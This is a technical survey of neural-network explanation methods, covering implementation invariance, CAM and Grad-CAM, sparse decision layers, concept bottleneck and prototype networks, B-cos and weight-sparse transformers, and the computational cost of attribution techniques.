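If two networks give the same output for every possible input, query-only methods must give them the same explanations, apart from differences caused by random sampling. Methods that use only the gradient with respect to the input must also give them the same explanations, because identical functions have identical gradients. Methods that use activations or layer rules can give them different explanations.

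Sundararajan and colleagues made it an axiom, called implementation invariance, that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same explanations. The argument is that an explanation of how the inputs led to the output should depend only on the relation between inputs and outputs, so any difference between the two explanations must come from how the networks were implemented.

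LRP violates the axiom, and You and colleagues proved that AttnLRP's rule for products does too. Their example is the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. When a network computes this as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the rule assigns half of the 24 to $x_3$ and splits the other half equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. The scores change to 12, 6 and 6 when the network computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ instead. With a baseline of zero, both Shapley values and integrated gradients give each input 8 in either network.

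You and colleagues also tested a small attention network without softmax, which can multiply its matrices in either order and get the same result. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for the two orders, while AttnLRP's scores for them had a correlation of 0.79. Passing this invariance test did not make a method agree with occlusion: integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores, and AttnLRP had one near zero. In a real transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this particular regrouping, and You and colleagues only suggest that similar violations may occur there.

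For some layers, a developer can remove the problem by first rewriting the network in a standard form. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations. The developer can merge each of these into the preceding convolution without changing the network's output, and LRP then has the same structure to work on in both versions. You et al. propose something similar for whole attention blocks but don't develop it.

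One objection to the axiom is that a developer who wants to repair a network may need to tell apart two networks that make the same predictions. For example, the rotated network of Bau and colleagues could make the same predictions as the original without having any unit that detects watermarks. Switching off such a unit in the original could remove the fault, but the rotated network spreads the same information over many units, and switching off any one of them would also damage other functions. The developer could not work out where to intervene from an explanation that was identical for both networks.

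Internal methods have guided this kind of intervention. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find the neurons behind a language model's statement that ice bears live in the Arctic. They changed the answer to "Desert" by switching off a neuron associated with cold and activating one associated with dry climates. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) describes stopping LRP at an inner layer of a transformer to score its attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run in parallel in one layer. Occluding the input can't produce either result, though researchers with access to the activations could switch off neurons one at a time.

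The reply justifies different explanations when the subject is a neuron or a mechanism, because the two networks differ there, but it doesn't justify AttnLRP's scores for $x_1 x_2 x_3$. Those scores are for the inputs, which play the same part in both networks. A developer who saw $x_3$'s score fall from 12 to 6 after a programmer regrouped the multiplication might look for a change in behaviour when there was none.

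## Must the network be changed before it can be explained?

Occlusion, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP explain a network without changing it. CAM does so only if the network already has the final layers that CAM requires. Otherwise, the developer has to rebuild and retrain part of it. Other methods require a new layer in the middle of the network or a different design.

| What changes | Examples | What the developer must train |
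|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Occlusion, LIME, Grad-CAM, LRP | No part of the network |
| The final layers | CAM, sparse decision layers | A new ending, and for CAM usually the earlier layers too |
| An inserted layer | Concept bottleneck models, prototype networks | Usually the whole network |
| The whole design | B-cos networks, weight-sparse transformers | The whole network |

### Changed backward rules and auxiliary models

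Some methods, including guided backpropagation and LRP, change the rule for the backward pass but not the network itself. In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient that arrives from the layer above. The forward pass stays the same, so the network makes the same predictions, but the resulting map no longer shows the network's true gradient. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried guided backpropagation on a photo of a cat and a dog. The maps were sharp, but those for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical, so they couldn't show which animal supported which class.

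Other methods leave the network unchanged and train an auxiliary model to explain it. These auxiliary models include LIME's simple model, sparse autoencoders and the transcoders used in attribution graphs. The original network still makes the predictions, but the auxiliary model may represent it inaccurately.

### What CAM costs in accuracy

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* and measured how much accuracy classifiers lost when modified to use it. They replaced the last layers of three classifiers with a convolutional layer, global average pooling and a new linear layer, then trained the altered networks further on the 1.3 million ImageNet photos. Top-1 error is the share of photos for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among the five highest.

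| Network | Top-1 error before (%) | Top-1 error after (%) | Top-5 error before (%) | Top-5 error after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2 | 33.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 26.3 |
| AlexNet, with two more convolutional layers | 42.6 | 44.9 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the loss as 1–2% in most cases. That fits the top-5 errors, but the top-1 errors rose by 8.5 points for the plain AlexNet and by 2.2 to 3.1 points for the other networks.

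GoogLeNet already ended in global average pooling, so CAM could have explained it without any change to the network. Zhou and colleagues still removed some of its layers to get finer resolution, which enlarged the last feature maps from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The altered network classified photos less accurately but located objects better, with a top-1 localisation error of 56.4% instead of 60.1%.

Grad-CAM made the new ending unnecessary by using gradients to calculate the weights that CAM takes from the last layer. Selvaraju and colleagues could therefore use a standard VGG-16, which had a top-1 classification error of 30.38%, compared with 33.40% for the CAM version. The two methods located objects about equally well, with top-1 localisation errors of 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 57.20% for CAM, and top-5 errors of 46.41% and 45.14%. Grad-CAM also works on networks that write captions or answer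 questions about pictures, which can't end in the way CAM requires. There is now little reason to rebuild a classifier just to get a CAM heatmap.

### Sparse decision layers

Replacing the final layer can still be worthwhile if the new one is easier to understand. The last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet combines 2,048 features into 1,000 class scores, using about two million weights. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) keep all the earlier layers fixed and fit a new final layer in which most weights are exactly zero.

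They use a statistical technique called the elastic net. For a single numerical output, it solves

$$\min_{\beta,\,\beta_0}\; \frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\beta + \beta_0 - y\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big).$$

Each row of $X$ holds the features of one of the $N$ training examples, $y$ holds the correct outputs, and $\beta$ and $\beta_0$ are the weights and the constant to be fitted. The first term measures the error, and the second penalises the squares and absolute values of the weights, in proportions set by $\alpha$. The overall strength of the penalty is set by $\lambda$. Classification uses the same penalty with a different error term.

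The absolute values produce the zeros. Suppose a single feature, scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, has a correlation of 0.3 with the similarly scaled output. With $\alpha = 1$, the best weight is $0.3 - \lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 0.3, and exactly zero otherwise. As $\lambda$ increases, features that predict the output weakly drop out before those that predict it strongly. The program fits a series of layers, from one with no features to one with all of them. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. Fitting the series for ImageNet took a matter of hours on one graphics card.

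The ImageNet layer needed only 20 to 30 features per class. In the table, "top features" means the features with the largest weights, ten for images and five for text, with all the others switched off.

| Task | Original layer, accuracy (%) | Sparse layer, accuracy (%) | Original, top features only (%) | Sparse, top features only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03 | 72.24 | 58.46 | 69.78 |
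| Places-10 (scenes) | 83.30 | 77.40 | 83.60 | 77.40 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.51 | 90.37 | 53.10 | 90.37 |
| Toxic comments | 83.33 | 82.47 | 55.35 | 82.33 |

Accuracy fell by less than two points on three of the tasks and by almost six on Places-10. The right half of the table matters more for debugging. A developer who looked only at the five strongest features of the original toxicity classifier would be studying a model that does little better than chance, whereas the sparse layer's five strongest features reproduce nearly all of its accuracy.

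Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use these features. They showed online workers pictures of five features, chosen at random from those a layer used for some class, along with the features' weights but not the name of the class. The workers then picked which of three photos they thought the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original, where guessing would give 33%.

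The researchers also looked for the causes of wrong predictions. Setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's mistakes. Workers who knew neither the correct nor the predicted class said that the predicted class's top feature was present in about 71% of these photos, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. So the mistakes often had a visible cause, such as red tips that led the model to predict "maracas". Deleting the feature may still be a bad repair, because correct predictions on other photos may depend on it.

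The most useful finding concerned a language model that other researchers had retrained because its predecessor treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. A sparse layer revealed that the retraining had reversed this fault. Such words no longer counted towards toxicity but made up 43% of the words associated with features for *non*-toxic comments. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the model had classified correctly changed its answer to non-toxic 74.4% of the time.

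### Concept bottleneck models

A sparse decision layer uses whatever features the network has learned, and someone still has to work out what they mean. A concept bottleneck model fixes their meaning in advance. It computes

$$\hat{y} = h(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi$ is a deep network that turns the image $x$ into scores for named concepts and $h$ is a simple model, often linear, that turns those scores into a prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the idea on knee X-rays, where the output was the severity of arthritis, and on photos of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape as the concepts. It reports accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on both tasks. The additional cost is in labelling, since the training images need labels for the concepts as well as the classes.

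The design lets a person correct a concept's score and see the prediction change. Suppose the "horse" score is twice the "mane" score plus the "hooves" score. If the network gives "mane" only 0.1 because the animal has turned its head, a developer can change it to 1, which raises the "horse" score by 1.8.

However, the concept scores may not mean what their names suggest. A network trained to predict both concepts and classes can use small differences in a score, such as 0.62 instead of 0.67, to pass extra information to $h$. This is called concept leakage. Restricting every concept to 0 or 1 reduces leakage, but in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models restricted this way started with much worse performance than models trained with a penalty on excess information. They also improved much more slowly when only a few concepts were corrected. These tests replaced predicted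 concepts with the true values, so they show what a perfect expert could achieve.

A correction also applies to only one photo, so if the horse classifier has learned to predict "mane" whenever the photographer's watermark appears, someone would have to correct it every time. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) therefore have an expert permanently delete unwanted concepts. They work with models that discover their own concepts, since a list written by people would rarely include "watermark". Deletion alone can fail because other concepts may carry the same information, or because the model may have learned too little from the proper evidence to rely on it.

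Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to retrain the model. It first records how strongly each training image activates them. It then trains a small classifier to tell the real pairs of activations and labels from pairs in which the labels have been shuffled. If $\eta_i$ is the estimated probability that the pair for image $i$ comes from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

$$u_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1-\eta_i}.$$

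Suppose a training set has 100 horses, 80 of them with a watermark, and 100 cows, 20 of them with a watermark. Watermarked horses make up 40% of the data but would make up 25% if labels and watermarks were unrelated, so each gets a weight of 25/40 = 0.625. Horses without a watermark make up 10%, so each gets 25/10 = 2.5. Each group of horses now has a total weight of 50, and the watermark no longer predicts the label. CBDebug also pastes pictures of the unwanted concepts into some training images, because very large weights on a few images can make training unstable.

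Enouen and Galhotra report that this raised accuracy by up to 26% on the group of images where it was lowest. The method depends on the expert recognising every unwanted concept. It also treats a concept as bad for all classes or for none, although water, for example, may be a misleading background for a bird but good evidence for a snorkel.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProtoPNet, which learns several prototypes for each class. Training replaces each prototype with the activations of the most similar patch from a training photo of that class, so a person can look at the patch. For a new photo, the network finds the closest match to each prototype and adds up the similarities with a linear layer. The explanation might be that one part of the photo resembles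 the mane in one training image and another part resembles the hooves in a second.

Chen and colleagues reported accuracies at most a few points below those of the corresponding ordinary networks. A developer can delete a prototype that shows the watermark, but the network may already have a similar one or learn one later. ProtoPDebug, a later method that Enouen and Galhotra describe, adds a penalty during retraining so that the network stops using patches a user has rejected.

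The network compares activations, so patches it treats as similar may not look similar to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues made barely visible changes to photos that caused a prototype of one part of a bird to match an unrelated part. Even in an unaltered photo, a matching patch, like a bright region in a heatmap, does not show which property mattered.

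### B-cos networks

B-cos networks change the basic operation of every layer so that the network yields its own heatmap. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace the usual weighted sum with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\; \hat{w}^\top x,$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $\cos(x,w)$ measures how closely the input points in the same direction. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. Take an input of length 2. If it points exactly along the weights, the output is 2 for any $B$. If the cosine is only 0.5, the output is 1 for $B = 1$ but 0.5 for $B = 2$. A neuron can therefore respond strongly only to an input that resembles its weights, and training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images.

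Because the layers have no added constants, the whole network reduces to

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

for each input. The matrix $W(x)$ gives every input value its contribution to each class, and the contributions add up exactly to the score. The network also receives each colour value together with its opposite, so a black pixel isn't a row of zeros. Black lettering can therefore get a score, unlike in integrated gradients with a black baseline.

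Böhle and colleagues report that their networks are about as accurate on ImageNet as ordinary versions of the same architectures. The network must have this design, but Arya, Rao and colleagues showed in *B-cosification* (2024) that developers can convert an existing network and train it further, using much less compute than training a new one from scratch.

A B-cos network has no named concept or prototype to delete, so a developer has to correct it through training, for example by penalising contributions from outside the object. The pixel contributions sum exactly to the network's output, but subtracting the watermark's share doesn't give the output for an image without the watermark. $W(x)$ depends on the whole image, so removing the watermark also changes the contributions of the remaining pixels.

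### Weight-sparse transformers

The softmax linear unit (SoLU), an early attempt to make single neurons in language models easier to interpret, multiplies each neuron's value by its share in a softmax over the layer. If two neurons have the values 4 and 1, this gives about 3.8 and 0.05, which nearly removes the weaker value. More neurons became interpretable. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, that the mixing of many features had moved into the faint activations, which a later rescaling step could amplify again.

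In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead constrained the weights throughout the network. After every training step, their program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

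The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues prepared 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and connections that could still perform the task when they fixed everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance.

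The circuit for closing a string has just nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding tokens, so a long list could mislead it. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues identified this weakness by reading the circuit, then confirmed that the full model failed to close nested lists correctly once they were long enough.

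But a small circuit isn't necessarily the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then set a nonsense task in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about 10 nodes.

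In another test, the model had to continue sentences about two people with "him" or "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. When they had the same gender, the full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. These circuits used a rule that worked for the search examples but that the full model didn't rely on. Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. He also set the unused nodes to zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful, so his results don't directly refute those of Gao and colleagues.

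*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses a language model to describe when a single weight matters and checks the description on new text, instead of searching for circuits. By this test, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models were interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two ordinary ones. The sparse models did clearly better, but most of their nonzero weights still lacked a satisfactory description.

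The main obstacle is scale. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained larger models, with about 416 million weights, but up to 90% of these were zero. The sparsest therefore had about 42 million nonzero weights, a smaller increase than the total suggests. In all the new models, at least one weight in ten was nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' models, and their only task was to predict steps in mathematical proofs.

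*Sparse Transformer* (2026) is slightly more encouraging. It limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights, and finds that making the network moderately wider can offset the harm that extreme sparsity does to its predictions. Barez and colleagues still describe the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as unsolved. No one has trained a weight-sparse model that approaches the abilities of the leading language models, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone will.

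### Should high-stakes uses require readable networks?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that people shouldn't rely on post-hoc explanations for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. She reasons that an explanation that matched the network completely would make the network unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the person affected can't tell where. She also argues that a readable model need not be less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules about age and criminal record predicted reoffending about as well as a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

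That example is strong because the inputs already mean something. For a decision based on a dozen recorded facts, a developer should try a readable model first and, if it isn't good enough, explain why. A single pixel means nothing, so a deep network must turn an image's pixels into concepts or prototypes before a person can read the rest of the model. Concept bottleneck models leave that network, $\phi$, as hard to read as any other. A doctor can see that "bone spurs" raised the arthritis grade and still not know whether the concept score came from bone spurs or a hospital's marker in the image. To find out, somebody has to compute a heatmap for that score, and heatmaps are a post-hoc method.

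Selvaraju and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because they explain the best available network as it is. This argument holds for accuracy, but it doesn't answer Rudin's worry about faithfulness. It is stronger for someone who has to examine a network that is already in use or belongs to another company, since that person can't choose its design.

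The accuracy lost by using a readable design varies too widely for a general rule. The sparse decision layer lost 1.8 points on ImageNet and 5.9 on Places-10, while B-cos networks lost little. In medicine, even a two-point loss may mean missed diagnoses, but a more accurate model may be relying on a shortcut that fails at the next hospital. Rudin's preference for readable designs is therefore reasonable for images when the design comes close in accuracy and someone has checked its concepts. For large language models, no readable design of comparable ability exists yet.

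### Does the altered network have the original's faults?

A developer who plans to deploy the altered network can look for faults in it directly. But if the original stays in use, the faults found in the altered network may not match the original's, because retraining may remove a fault, add one, or produce the same wrong answers in a new way.

Using a sparse decision layer gives the altered network the best chance of resembling the original, because all the earlier layers stay the same. When Wong and colleagues gave the unaltered toxicity model the same comments with "christianity" added, it classified 62.2% as non-toxic, compared with 74.4% for the sparse version. The fault carried over, although the 62.2% includes any comments that the unaltered model would have misclassified without the extra word. Other findings carried over less well. Word substitutions chosen using the sparse layer's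 features to reverse the classification of a film review worked 73.1% of the time on the sparse model and 52.2% on the original.

The sparse layer may also hide faults in the original model. Workers who examined the ImageNet features judged a smaller share of the recognisable patterns to be spurious in the sparse model than in the original. This is an advantage if the sparse model replaces the original, but a developer who uses the sparse layer to inspect the original would miss some of its shortcuts.

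More extensive retraining further weakens the connection to the original network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trained GPT-2, an existing language model, so that each token attended to fewer others. The resulting attention patterns matched the original's more often than chance would predict, but only to a limited extent. The paper doesn't treat this limited match as a failure, because the aim was to reorganise the computation, but it is a failure if the goal is to debug the original GPT-2.

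Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. A bridged sparse model is an auxiliary model and, like other auxiliary models, needs experiments on the original before it can be trusted.

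Some faults carry over between networks even without a bridge. The long-list trick also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, which shared no weights with the sparse one. Explaining an altered network can therefore suggest likely faults in the original, which are usually easy to check. If a retrained horse classifier turns out to depend on a watermark, the developer can paste the watermark onto photos of cows and run the original on them. But if retraining removed a fault, explaining the altered network won't lead the developer to check the original for it.

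## What does an explanation cost?

Most post-hoc methods need no work in advance but some for every explanation, while a readable network takes a lot of work to train and little to explain afterwards. To compare them, a developer has to consider five kinds of overhead separately: the computation for each explanation, one-off training, any slowdown in the network's ordinary predictions, extra data and labels, and the time people spend reading the results. A method can be low on one and high on another. For example, LRP can explain a photo in about five milliseconds, but a person could need nearly two weeks to look through the heatmaps for a whole dataset.

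### Counting passes

Passes through the network usually account for most of the computation, so counting them gives a rough estimate of a method's overhead that doesn't depend on the hardware. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists pass counts for common methods. Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and LRP each take one forward and one backward pass. Integrated gradients takes one of each per step along its path, and SmoothGrad takes one of each per noisy copy of the image. The table applies these counts to a photo of 224 by 224 pixels.

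| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM or LRP | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Occlusion on a 7 by 7 grid | 50 | 0 |
| Occlusion with 32-pixel patches, moved 16 pixels at a time | 170 | 0 |
| Occlusion of single pixels | 50,177 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values on a 7 by 7 grid | about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 0 |

Occlusion needs one pass for each region and one for the intact photo. Moving the patches 8 pixels at a time instead of 16 raises the number of regions from 169 to 625, so the computation grows quickly as the map gets finer.

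If the developer wants a heatmap for every class, however, occlusion needs fewer passes than LRP. One forward pass gives the scores of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the 50 passes on a 7 by 7 grid are enough for 1,000 occlusion heatmaps. LRP would need 1,000 backward passes, one from each class score.

Exact Shapley values require a forward pass for each of the $2^{49}$ possible sets of visible regions. The VGG-16 timings of Samek and colleagues imply roughly 600 forward passes a second, and at that rate one photo would take almost 30,000 years. Kernel SHAP therefore samples the sets. A sample of 2,000 sets would take about three seconds at the same rate, but halving the random error requires about four times as many sets.

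The alternative is to use fewer features. *llmSHAP* (2025) judges faster methods against exact Shapley values, but its timings cover only 4 to 10 features, each a symptom in a patient description. Exact values require evaluating every subset of the features, and ten features have 1,024 subsets. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) divides a programming prompt into meaningful parts instead of tokens, which usually means far fewer runs of the model. In one of its examples, two parts received about 78% of the total attribution. This result is quick to read but doesn't show which word in a long part mattered.

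### Explaining 50,000 photos

Samek and colleagues measured how many explanations per second three methods produced on a graphics card. The times for 50,000 photos follow by division.

| Method | VGG-16, per second | VGG-16, 50,000 photos | ResNet-50, per second | ResNet-50, 50,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2.4 | 5.8 hours | 4.0 | 3.5 hours |
| Integrated gradients | 5.8 | 2.4 hours | 8.7 | 1.6 hours |
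| LRP | 204.1 | 4 minutes | 188.7 | 4 minutes |

These measurements are several years old, and all the methods would run faster on newer hardware. The ratios between their run times should change less because they mostly depend on the number of passes. Integrated gradients used 25 gradient evaluations per photo, each with about as many passes as one LRP explanation, so it should take about 25 times as long as LRP. It took 35 times as long on VGG-16 and 22 times as long on ResNet-50. An LRP explanation took about as long as three forward passes, so occlusion, with 170 passes, should take about 57 times as long as LRP. It took 85 times as long on VGG-16 and 47 times as long on ResNet-50.

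Which of the two slower methods takes longer depends on their settings. On a 7 by 7 grid, occlusion would need 50 passes instead of 170 and take about 1.7 hours on VGG-16, less than integrated gradients. Integrated gradients with 300 steps, the top of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested, would take about 29 hours.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which ordinary integrated gradients took 1.586 milliseconds per step. At 25 steps per photo, 50,000 photos would take 33 minutes instead of 2.4 hours, although the two tests may differ in more than their hardware. The paper's own variant, meant to give more stable scores, took 25% longer per step. Another variant took about six times as long because it blurs the image at every step, which adds time that a count of passes doesn't include.

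### Timings for text models

Each pass through a large language model takes much longer than one through VGG-16. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, using one graphics card with 48 GB of memory. The model classified film reviews from IMDb, a standard collection of 50,000, as positive or negative.

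They also measured faithfulness by deleting tokens in order of importance, 5% at a time, and recording how often the classification changed. A higher deletion score is better. Deleting tokens in random order scored 0.177.

| Method | Seconds per review | Time for 50,000 reviews | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.63 | 8.8 hours | 0.168 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 3.7 days | 0.169 |
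| ReAGent | 17.5 | 10.1 days | 0.182 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.2 | 26.2 days | 0.262 |

ReAGent uses a second language model to suggest replacements for tokens, and Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's representation to zero. Value Zeroing was the slowest method and had the best deletion score, partly because both the method and the test remove tokens. But the attention weights from the last layer, which the model computes anyway, scored 0.257. On a set of yes/no questions about short passages, gradient saliency beat Value Zeroing by 0.296 to 0.249. So a developer can't assume that a slower method is more faithful.

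ReAGent scored low, but Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings because the full method needed too much computation. It might have done better with more.

Longer outputs multiply these times. The classifier outputs a single word, but a language model that writes 200 tokens makes 200 predictions, and explaining all of them takes 200 attributions.

SHAP can be slower still. In *Rule of Thumb* (2026), it took an average of 1,320 seconds (22 minutes) to explain a language model's prediction of the outcome of one court case. At that rate, 50,000 explanations would take about two years. The paper's own method does nearly all its computation once, so it took 1,160 seconds for the first explanation and less than 0.1 milliseconds for each one after that. It was faster than SHAP even for a single case, but its speed doesn't show that its explanations are faithful.

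### Explainers trained in advance

An amortised explainer is a second network that the developer trains to predict the scores a slow method would give. It then explains each new input in one forward pass, so the training time is spread over many explanations. If training takes 10 hours and the slow method takes 4 seconds per photo, the explainer starts to save time after about 9,000 photos. It therefore makes sense for a large dataset but not for a few suspicious cases.

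The obvious difficulty is that the explainer needs examples to learn from, and accurate Shapley values are exactly what the developer can't afford. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, show that rough estimates are enough if they are right on average. Let $a(x)$ be the exact scores for input $x$, $\tilde{a}(x)$ a cheap estimate and $a_\theta(x)$ the explainer's output. If the estimates are right on average, then

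$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_\theta(x) - \tilde{a}(x)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_\theta(x) - a(x)\rVert^2 + N,$$

where $N$ is the variance of the estimates. Training can only reduce the left side, which compares the explainer with the estimates. But $N$ doesn't depend on the explainer, so whatever reduces the left side also reduces the explainer's true error.

Suppose the watermark's true score is 0.5 in many similar photos, and the quick estimates are 0.2 for half of them and 0.8 for the rest. With squared error, the best single prediction is the average, 0.5, even though every estimate was wrong by 0.3, so this noise only slows training. But if the method is biased and always gives 0.6, the explainer learns 0.6, and more training data won't correct it. Covert and colleagues warn that one fast method for estimating Shapley values has a bias large enough to matter.

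In reported results, amortisation is often about ten times faster than existing methods for feature attribution and for data valuation, which measures how much each training example affects a model's accuracy. For data valuation, it helped when there were more than about 1,000 examples.

Other researchers have used the same idea on quite different models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) trains BERT to predict Shapley estimates for the words of a text. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) does the same for neural operators, which predict one function from another, and uses a single explainer for every input. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) trains the predictive model itself to output Shapley values along with its answer. This removes the extra pass for each explanation but adds many passes during training, because the model has to run on inputs with random sets of features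 replaced. The developer also can't use the method on a network already in service.

### Explanation masks and their errors

Some trained explainers produce a mask, which marks the parts of an input that the original network needs. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) trains an explainer that outputs a separate mask for every class in a single pass. During training, the classifier stays fixed and processes each photo twice, once with only the part the mask selects and once with only the rest. The explainer learns to make the first version easy to classify and the second uninformative, while keeping the masks small and smooth.

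The masks distinguish classes well. In photos of cats, VGG-16 gave "cat" an average probability of 73%. This fell to 61% when only the area in the "cat" mask was visible, and to 6% when only the area in the "dog" mask was visible. For RISE, the query-only method that hides random parts of a photo, the figures were 50% and 42%. This comparison left out two methods because they took too long to run. For the same reason, another test used only 1,000 of more than 41,000 photos.

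The explainer is less reliable on unusual photos. In one, its "horse" mask spread over some bars below the animal, while four other methods mostly marked the horse. Stalder and colleagues note that the classifier may have learned to associate the bars with horses. The mask alone doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the bars or the explainer is wrong.

Training also favours certain kinds of explanation. The explainer learns from the correct labels of the classifier's training photos, and training penalises it if its mask for an object in the photo covers less than a minimum area. If the horse classifier relied on lettering smaller than this minimum, the penalty would push the explainer to mark something else as well. A watermark in 1% of the photos would also contribute little to the training loss, so the explainer might learn to mark the animal every time. An amortised explainer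 is probably least accurate on rare faults, which are the ones a developer most needs help to find.

One way to check a mask is to run the original network on the masked inputs. When Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019) did this with a film review classifier in *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%, so the masks kept most but not all of the evidence.

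Good performance on masked inputs doesn't prove that a mask is faithful. For a network that predicts how well chemicals dissolve, the masks slightly reduced the average error, from 0.846 to 0.831. They may have removed distracting information, or the mask network may have done some of the prediction itself. For example, a mask network could in principle detect that a review is negative and then highlight any word that leads the classifier to predict that.

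A mask can also be optimised for one photo at a time, which avoids the need for a large training set. In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) train a small new network for each photo in 4,000 rounds. Samek and colleagues used only 25 gradient evaluations for integrated gradients. When Byra and Skibbe repeated the training from different starting weights, some photos got plausible masks that didn't overlap at all. An amortised explainer gives only one mask per class, so its users may not see that another would have done equally well.

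### Training sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also has to be trained once, which takes a lot of computation, and more for a larger dictionary. If a layer has $d$ activations per token and the dictionary has $m$ features, the encoder and decoder together have about $2dm$ weights. In a language model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, about the size of the one Huang and Chan tested, each layer might have 4,096 activations per token. A dictionary 16 times as large would have 65,536 features, so its autoencoder would have $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 65{,}536$, or about 537 million, weights. Autoencoders for all 32 layers would have about 17 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model itself.

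A common rule of thumb is that running a network takes two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training it takes six. Training all 32 autoencoders would therefore take about six times as much computation per token as running the language model. The total is still far less than the computation needed to train the model, because language models are trained on trillions of tokens and an autoencoder may need only billions.

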